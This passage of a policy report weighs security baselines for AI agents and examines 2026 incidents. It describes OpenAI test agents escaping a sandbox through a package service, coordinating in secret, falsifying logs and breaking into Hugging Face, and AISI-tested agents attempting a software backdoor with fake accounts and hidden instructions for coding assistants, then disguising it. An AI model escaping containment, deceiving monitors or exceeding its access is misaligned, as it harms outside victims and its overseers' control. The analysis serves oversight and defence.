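| What is required | Standards for inventories, identity, monitoring, logs and revocable access | Loyalty, data protection and security; platforms must admit approved agents | The ability to slow or stop a model; incident reports |
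| Who checks | Mainly federal buyers | The FTC, with independent vetting bodies | DHS |
| What harm it addresses | Unknown, hijacked or misbehaving agents | Misuse of a user's data and accounts | Catastrophes involving the most powerful models |

### The arguments in Congress

*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the Trump administration's opposition to regulating AI as steadfast. The administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, and in September US officials urged other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach. The White House prefers voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, AI executives signed one at the White House that described "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Senators debate liability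 for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, replied that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Several Republican senators at that hearing stressed competition with China. That is a serious argument against limits on training, but a weaker one against a security baseline, which does not stop anyone from building a better model. Lawler uses the same argument to support the Stop Rogue AI Act. IANS quotes him warning against pausing AI while other countries race ahead, and he adds that a pause would not produce an inventory of the agents already on a hospital's network.

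Opponents of new rules also say that the government should use the laws it already has. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed to laws against hacking, fraud and theft. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and in many of the recent cases nobody had asked the agent to break into anything.

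Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute, made a better version of the argument at the same hearing. He said people had "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", and that the law could require them to take reasonable care. A baseline regulates most of these choices, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to specify reasonable care in advance or let courts and agencies decide after something goes wrong.

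Judging security only after something goes wrong has a poor precedent. The FTC already punishes companies for weak data security, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company. The order required a reasonable security programme without saying what that meant, and the court found it too vague to enforce. NIST standards for agents could help define reasonable security. Courts often look at industry standards when judging negligence, so even voluntary standards could affect who pays after an accident.

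Burlison also asked how effective a rule would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. If Congress passed the Stop Rogue AI Act in mid-2027, NIST's standards could arrive in mid-2028, and contract clauses would probably come later. But the bill leaves the details to NIST, and its main subjects should still be relevant in 2028, because organisations will need to know which agents they have and what those agents did, whatever models they use.

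Other proposals concentrate on developers. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that supports the Kill Switch Act, asked Congress to require pre-release tests for dangerous hacking abilities, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. In November, two Democrats and a Republican outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who disagrees with much of his party on this, plans a bill that would hold AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His approach would cover both groups that can cause harm, but it would act mainly after the harm has occurred.

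The three agent bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold the House majority in the new Congress. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Smalley reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A law looks more likely than it did a year ago, but the president could still veto it.

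### Official guidance

Governments have issued advice faster than they have passed laws. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies issued joint guidance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed in August, and Canada published recommendations on containment in December.

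Singapore's framework and the joint guidance give organisations the same core advice, which is to limit an agent's permissions to what its task needs, monitor what it does and involve a person before it takes a consequential action. Both also recommend starting with low-risk work and expanding gradually. A manufacturer following this advice might let its invoice agent only draft payments for the first few months, then let it make small payments while still requiring human approval for large ones.

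They differ more in emphasis. The joint guidance comes from security agencies and treats an agent mainly as a computer system that attackers can exploit. Singapore also addresses who within a company is responsible for the agent's decisions and what the agent's users need to know. It warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which can lead a person to approve every payment without reading it and so provide very little protection.

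NIST had started work on agents before the Stop Rogue AI Act appeared. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and in February NIST launched a standards initiative for them. One early project deals with how an agent proves its identity and how other systems verify what it is allowed to do. The bill would set a deadline for NIST's work and extend it to more subjects.

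The 2026 guidance could become binding without new legislation. When Britain's data protection regulator fined Capita, it used outside guidance to decide what "appropriate" security meant. A regulator investigating a leak caused by an agent could use the 2026 guidance the same way, but a company would learn how strictly the regulator interprets it only after the leak.

### What EU law requires of agents

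The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranked job applicants would therefore fall under the list however little compute was used to train its model, while the invoice agent does not.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, and its deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system and stop it, and the deployer must give that job to someone with the right training and authority. Article 15 requires appropriate cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. That description fits prompt injection, though the article doesn't mention it by name. None of the three articles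 specifically requires least privilege or egress control.

The developers of most high-risk systems on the list assess their own compliance, and the maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU's July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

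Using a general-purpose agent can give a company legal duties that few small firms would realise they had and even fewer could meet. Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the organisation responsible for bringing the system to market. Suppose the furniture manufacturer has a general office assistant and the head of accounts asks it to rank applicants for a bookkeeping job. That one request may make the manufacturer the provider of a high-risk system, and it would then need technical documentation, a risk management process and suitable logs.

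Classifying agents by use also leaves gaps. A coding agent with administrator rights over a company's whole network may not be high-risk under the Act, although a hijacker could do far more damage with it than with a tool that sorts CVs. Impact tiers based on access, like those adapted from electricity grid rules, would cover this agent.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a security baseline. It covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, including software, and places most of the work on manufacturers. Products must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and as few openings for attackers as possible. They must also be able to record security-relevant activity, though users can opt out. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe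 security incidents, with the first warning due within 24 hours.

An agent that a company downloads and installs would generally be a product under this act. One that people use entirely through a website may fall outside it, because the act covers remote services mainly when they are part of a product. The act also doesn't require the buyer to configure the agent well. A vendor could ship the invoice agent with logging turned on and no permissions, and the manufacturer that bought it could still give it access to payroll on the first day.

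### How ready are deployers?

Evidence suggests that many organisations would not meet a baseline today. IBM's break-in tests of two commercial agent products found excessive privileges and open network access in both. The *AgentRiskBOM* study scored coding agents 34.6 out of 100 for auditability. This suggests that many deployers would struggle to show an inspector what their agents had done, though it doesn't mean that the agents cause harm.

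The American lender whose agents checked applicants' identities had to modify every existing tool before its auditors could trace actions to individual cases. Legislators could therefore apply logging duties to new agents quickly and give existing ones more time to comply.

None of this shows how common the problems are. The sponsors' claim that most organisations can't count their agents is plausible, but it comes from a press release. A government could get better evidence by asking a random sample of companies to list their agents, then sending testers to look for any that were missed.

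### What software can check

A baseline is easier to enforce when software can check compliance. Software can easily check some duties, but most also require a person to make a judgment.

| Duty | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every key known to belong to an agent has an entry | Whether staff run agents through their own logins |
| Egress control | A test connection to an unapproved address fails | Whether the agent needs each approved address |
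| Audit log | The fingerprints match and a test action appears | Whether the log contains enough to explain a decision |
| Revocable access | The agent's requests fail after someone revokes its key | Who may revoke it, and what the business does without it |
| Human approval | Every large payment has a recorded approval | Whether the approver understood the payment |
| Least privilege | Which permissions the agent has not used | Which permissions it needs |

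Least privilege is the hardest to automate. The reviewer wants to find permissions that the agent has but does not need. Software can't observe need, so it looks for permissions that the agent has but does not use:

excess permissions = granted − needed

what software can find = granted − used

Recent use doesn't always show whether an agent needs a permission. Suppose the invoice agent has nine permissions and has used six in the past 90 days. One of the three unused permissions lets the agent edit the supplier register, and the head of accounts should remove it. Another lets the agent read last year's invoices, which it will need when the accounts close in December. One of the six used permissions might also be unnecessary, perhaps because only a hijacker used it. The software still reduces the work from nine decisions to three, which makes a monthly review realistic, but someone should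 occasionally check the full list.

Software can also search for dangerous combinations of permissions, such as being allowed both to pay suppliers and to edit the supplier register. Once someone writes the rule that no agent may have both, a program can test every agent against it after each change. NIST could publish a few dozen such rules for common tasks, so small companies wouldn't have to think of them.

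Even when a log records human approval, it is hard to verify that the person reviewed the request. If a manager approves 300 payments in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each, the log will show a valid approval for every one. Software can flag that speed, but a manager who knows about the check could wait longer before clicking. A better test would be to occasionally insert a payment the manager should reject and see whether they do.

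### Small deployers

The furniture manufacturer probably has no security staff to build these tests. It bought the agent from a vendor that may have thousands of similar customers, and much of the testing work is the same for all of them. If the vendor spent €200,000 on automated tests and split the cost among 10,000 customers, each would pay €20. If those customers each built their own tests, they would spend far more in total and get worse results.

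This is a good reason to follow the Cyber Resilience Act and put as many duties as possible on the vendor. A rule could require every commercial agent to come with its own account, a log, an inventory entry in a standard format and a tool for testing its limits. It could also require the agent to start with no permissions. Vendors otherwise have an incentive to give agents broad access from the start, because such agents work immediately and impress the customer.

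The manufacturer would still have to decide which suppliers the agent may pay, how much it may spend and who reviews its access, because nobody else has the information. A firm that can't make these decisions should not give the agent a payment key. Making them might take the head of accounts a day at the start and an hour each quarter, which is small compared with the $388,600 that the US Small Business Administration estimates self-assessment costs a small defence contractor.

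A payroll bureau with six employees may hold bank details for thousands of people. Lighter rules for agents that can do little damage would protect those people better than a full exemption for firms with few staff, though the exemption would be simpler.

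## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, tested against a baseline

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to attack either company. This happened even though OpenAI has security staff, monitoring software and far more money than a six-person payroll bureau. OpenAI has since published enough about its defences to compare them with a baseline, control by control.

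### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

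OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone. By METR's count, about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. Many already had a correct answer but believed that a grader would reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

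| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
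| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert inside OpenAI leads staff to stop the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected them before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes monitoring software that uses language models to separate real attacks from routine alerts. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect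 the attack to its agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### Six controls

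| Control | Condition before the attack | Would a mandatory rule have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Present and tested, but too weak for these models | Perhaps not; an inspector might have approved it |
| Outbound access | Direct connections blocked, indirect route open | Probably, if the rule covered indirect routes |
| Credentials | Weak; many runs shared one until early July | It would have hindered the earlier intrusions more than the July attack |
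| Separation between runs | Intended, but absent in practice | Probably, though older baselines say little about it |
| Logging | Present, with some false entries | It helped investigators but stopped nothing |
| Response to alerts | Weak | Probably, if the rule also covered restarting |

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and a rule that only required an "isolated environment" would have changed nothing. Ordinary patching might have helped more on 19 July, when the agents used a publicly known flaw in the operating system beneath their sandbox. OpenAI describes this flaw as recent, so the company may have been within Cyber Essentials' 14-day patching deadline. Machines that run hacking tests need a shorter deadline, because the agents on them are looking for such flaws. Faster patching would have protected only OpenAI, though, since the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

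The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it let agents install software packages from an internal service that could reach the internet. The blogger Philipp Dubach sums up the design problem: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." An assessor applying the card standard might have accepted the connection as necessary, because the agents needed packages.

A better rule would also cover what each approved service can reach. The furniture manufacturer's invoice agent, for example, may connect to the company's database server. If that server can access the web, the agent's short list of approved addresses offers much less protection than it seems to. For the hacking tests, OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages in advance to a store with no outside connection. Researchers would have had to wait whenever an agent needed a new package, but the route the agents took would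 not have existed, whatever flaws the software contained.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service. In late June, agents used that credential and a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access. A rule requiring separate, limited credentials would have made that harder and made it easier to trace which agents were responsible. But OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July, so the shared credential alone can't explain the attack on Hugging Face.

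Removing it sooner, through tighter controls in the spring, might also have produced a research model less inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet route existed. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. Nobody has tested whether tighter controls would have changed the model, but the possibility is a reason to apply a baseline to training as well as to finished models.

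The agents also used other people's credentials. They found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where users had left them exposed. A rule for OpenAI could not have prevented those users from exposing their credentials.

Older baselines most neglect separation between runs, because they were written before anyone had reason to worry about thousands of programs cooperating on their own. Least privilege would not have kept the runs separate, since METR notes that agents could leave messages for one another with only the permissions needed to install packages. Each agent's permissions looked reasonable in isolation, and the danger came from giving them all access to the same service. A rule could require a separate copy of such a service for each run, at least in tests of hacking ability.

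Investigators could reconstruct events almost minute by minute from OpenAI's logs. But METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. These were small and obvious trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two describe different records. Chained fingerprints would not have caught these entries because they were false from the start, so the systems that receive an agent's requests need their own logs too.

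### Warnings that did not stop the test

The weakest control was the response to alerts. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. This information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes agents leaving one another messages on a public wiki in June and presumes that OpenAI shut them down. If it did, somebody at the company may have seen similar behavior outside its own network.

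The 27 June alert was much more specific. Responders traced it to agents scanning the research network during an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has not explained that advice in detail. The staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test were bound to set off security alarms. A useful rule would remove some of this ambiguity by defining the permitted target in advance and requiring the run to stop if there is any activity beyond it, even activity that resembles what the test is meant to measure.

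However, stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. OpenAI did stop the tests a week later, and its response looked competent. It took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. The responders had repaired the software without understanding that agents were cooperating, even though the May and June reports mentioned the message board.

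A rule about alerts should therefore also cover restarting a test. Before a test resumed, someone with authority over it would have to read every earlier report about the same system and sign a statement of what had caused the problem. This would take perhaps a day. The reviewer could still reach the wrong conclusion, but the person deciding on 7 July would have read about the May sighting and the June alert.

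On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff of dangerous activity within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed this timetable on 19 July, they would have paused the test by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

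The dates suggest that a baseline should also require companies to respond to serious alerts on weekends. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The attack on Hugging Face also began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Agents can operate on weekends too, so a baseline that allowed a response on the next working day would be of little use.

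OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or hacking. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the software after studying this incident. Even so, a rule requiring monitoring wherever agents have tools would have covered these tests.

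### Ordinary failures or unknown flaws?

Much of this supports the view that ordinary failures decided the outcome. OpenAI left a shared credential in place, connected a service used by hacking agents to the internet and did not act on repeated warnings. Capita's investigators would have recognised most of these problems. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and used "should" instead of "could" in the summary it published the same day.

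The opposing view is that the agents found flaws nobody knew about, so no patch existed and no checklist would have listed them. In an update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the flaw that let the agents reach the internet as previously unknown. The company has an interest in saying so, because an unknown flaw makes it look less careless, but Dubach notes that JFrog has also described working with OpenAI on the flaw. The agents used further unknown flaws inside Hugging Face. A company could have fully complied with Cyber Essentials, the card standard and the electricity grid's rules and still have run the same package service.

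The unknown flaws explain the escape better than how long the problem lasted. By the time agents reached Hugging Face, other agents had been leaving messages for about two months, and OpenAI staff had noticed them twice. A baseline with firm rules on indirect connections and restarting would probably have prevented this attack. It could not have guaranteed that models this capable would never escape, since they had already shown they could find a new route within days after one was closed.

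OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. It wrote that security fundamentals, including least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication, "remain as vital as ever", but that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends several independent controls for each security objective. In this incident, the block on internet access and the separation between agents both depended on the package service, so flaws in that one piece of software undermined two controls that had seemed independent.

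Communication between agents also weakens independent controls. Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and each would stop 99 agents in 100. If passing one barrier doesn't help with the next, a single agent's chance of passing all three is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

With 20,000 agents working alone, the chance that at least one gets out is about 2%. If they can share discoveries, the group would almost certainly get out, because about 200 agents could pass each barrier and any of them could tell the others how. These numbers are invented, but METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. Isolating the agents from each other might therefore help more than adding a fourth barrier.

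The models' behaviour also contributed to the incident. OpenAI later found that its standard instructions and supporting software for customers, which mostly guide the model rather than restrict it, can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a hundredth of the roughly 700 attackers would still be seven agents, and one might be enough to cause a compromise. OpenAI had also deliberately left its usual safeguards off to learn what the models could do without them. Requiring safeguards in every test would defeat that purpose, so a baseline should instead require stronger containment whenever a company turns them off.

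### Would a baseline cover an internal test?

A law that applied to "deployments" might have missed the whole incident. In the industry, "deploying" a model often means giving customers access to it, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's own safeguards followed the same distinction. Its agents for customers had classifiers, standard instructions and automatic review of risky actions, while these tests ran with fewer protections.

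A baseline that applied to any agent with credentials or a network connection would cover evaluations and training runs, including those in which OpenAI's agents first left one another messages in May. A research exemption could be limited to machines with no connection to anything else, so that a student testing a small agent on a disconnected laptop would not have to file anything.

Some of the usual duties would need adapting. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, too many to inventory by hand, and many ran for only a few days, so a quarterly access review would come too late. The company could instead review the template it uses to launch them and have software record every run, including who started it, which model it used and which services it could reach.

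Setting the right level of protection is harder. The ExploitGym agents would have been in the lowest tier of an access-based system like the one adapted from the grid's rules, because they could do little more than work on a practice target and install packages. But their skill at hacking made them dangerous, so the baseline protections for tests like this have to depend on the model's capabilities as well as its permissions.

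OpenAI's new internal rules already include a capability trigger within a security baseline. They require monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the more advanced Astra class, the requirement covers all use with tools. The developer can apply this trigger before release because it has already measured what the model can do.

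### What the existing laws contributed

OpenAI was already subject to the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 in July 2026, but neither law specified how to contain a hacking test or respond to an alert. OpenAI's account of the incident mentions its safety committees and voluntary risk framework, but no legal duty that affected the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. The laws may have influenced its preparations in ways outsiders can't see, but there is no sign that they prevented or shortened the attack.

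Capability-triggered laws may make such tests more common, because they rely on developers to find out whether their models are dangerous. The tests are still worthwhile, since a developer that never tested for hacking ability would not know which models needed the strongest protection. But a law that encourages dangerous tests should also specify how to contain them. A compute threshold could identify the few laboratories that must meet stricter containment rules.

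Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to publish this level of detail. State officials began asking questions after the damage was done, as in most HIPAA cases. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

### The remedies and who checked them

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym and removed the package service from the research environment that these tests used. It also stopped all use of the model behind most of the attack and locked its weights away. By late August it had announced longer-term changes:

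- Code from high-risk tests must run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled store of cached web pages for specific tasks.
- OpenAI's own models will regularly try to break the research environment's defences, so that staff can fix what they find.
- Clearer rules will set out when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

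The company also paused some training and delayed the release of Astra. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses a cause of the incident that firewall rules cannot.

These remedies match the failures well, and several go beyond any existing baseline. But the public has only OpenAI's word that they are in place. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings about the attack. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover the remedies, the effectiveness of the earlier safeguards or the break-in at OpenAI itself. Most of the evidence about which controls failed therefore comes from OpenAI, which ran them, although Hugging Face's account supports the parts that Hugging Face could observe.

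The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the company restricted their work to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. They could not query the main model. Many transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

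OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from redactions it noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also credits OpenAI with sharing far more data on the later visits, which substantially changed its understanding of the incident. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits the company for inviting outsiders at all, but objects that it chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

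After the attack, METR urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Under a voluntary system, researchers would still need the company's invitation. An enforceable baseline could give a regulator the right to inspect the logs and test the new sandbox, as electricity grid auditors can already inspect and test power companies' controls.

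## Harmful actions within granted access: the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic cases

OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to reach Hugging Face. In the same month, an agent in a British government test tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project, using internet access that the testers had given it. A baseline works mainly by limiting what an agent can reach, so it is less clear how much it can do about harm from access the agent was given.

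### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two practice networks for measuring hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent worked alone on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters that block hacking.

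In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses. The agent chose a public software project on GitHub and proposed a change containing malicious code. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the change, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried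 to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside it. OpenAI's agents had also faced impossible tasks. The error only partly explains the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents went outside the challenge even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

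### Telling the model that the target is real

AISI later tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with a simulator in place of the internet. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added new facts to it and let the model continue.

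The added facts indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. With about four of these facts in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

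The direct order therefore worked far better than the facts. It might work even better in the prompt, where a deployer would normally put it. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for an agent that can reach the public.

Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. Deployers should therefore not count a model's correct answers about company policy as a safeguard. The furniture manufacturer's invoice agent could correctly answer that it should not pay for goods that never arrived, and still pay for some by the next day.

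Mythos 5 often justified the attack by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. One common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they lacked the training information to check. Similarly, when Anthropic replayed a separate incident, Mythos 5 still attacked after the company made it clearer that the setting was not a simulation.

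Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, three of them from Anthropic, did so in at most 1% of runs. Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, so their good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

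When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason given in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. In one run, the network blocked its outgoing email, and a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, prevented it from opening a GitHub account. This is encouraging for a baseline, because ordinary obstacles stopped the model when its own judgement had not, though they may not stop its successors. The researchers suggest that this reliance on obstacles could partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra.

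### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Few deployers run hacking tests, so the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are closer to their situation. The review sorts them into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

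The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. On 18 July it was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

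Anthropic describes the impact of all these cases as minimal and considers them much less severe than its earlier hacking incidents. That seems right, but in Philadelphia a spam filter, not any precaution of Anthropic's, kept the tip from detectives. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI still lets its testers turn on internet access, but they must now justify doing so.

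### Access and authority

Access is what a system lets someone do, and authority is what the person in charge has agreed to. A hotel cleaner's key, for example, opens every room on the floor, but it doesn't entitle the cleaner to read the guests' letters. Employees usually understand the difference without being told. Haiku 4.5 had access to the police form because anyone can fill it in, but nobody at Anthropic had authorised a false murder tip.

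In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026), who designs permission systems for companies' agents, applies this distinction to the summer's incidents. Bhushan calls the attack on Hugging Face a containment failure because the agents defeated security controls to gain access, and the AISI case an authority failure because the agents already had the access they used and the sandbox worked as AISI had designed it.

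This understates how poorly the sandbox limited access. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but they didn't need to open accounts, send files to strangers or propose changes to other people's software. Under least privilege, they should not have had access to do any of that. A strict baseline would have treated the case as an ordinary failure to limit permissions, and limiting permissions can close much of the gap between access and authority.

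Bhushan proposes to narrow the gap further by tying each permission to a task and shrinking it whenever one program hands work to another. Suppose the head of accounts tells the invoice agent to settle invoice 1207, and the agent asks a second agent to confirm the delivery. The second agent would get a key that expires after five minutes and only lets it read one delivery record, so it could not pay anyone, even though the first agent could. Before paying, the payment service would check who had requested the payment and for which invoice. The American lender's checkpoint, which required a case number with every request, was a simpler version of this.

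Such a check would stop a payment that nobody had asked for, but many instructions are vague about what the agent is allowed to do. If a manager tells a coding agent to get a bug fixed, software can't determine whether that includes emailing the maintainer of someone else's project every morning until the bug is fixed.

### What an approved list would have stopped

| What the agent did | Would an approved list of destinations have stopped it? |
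|---|---|
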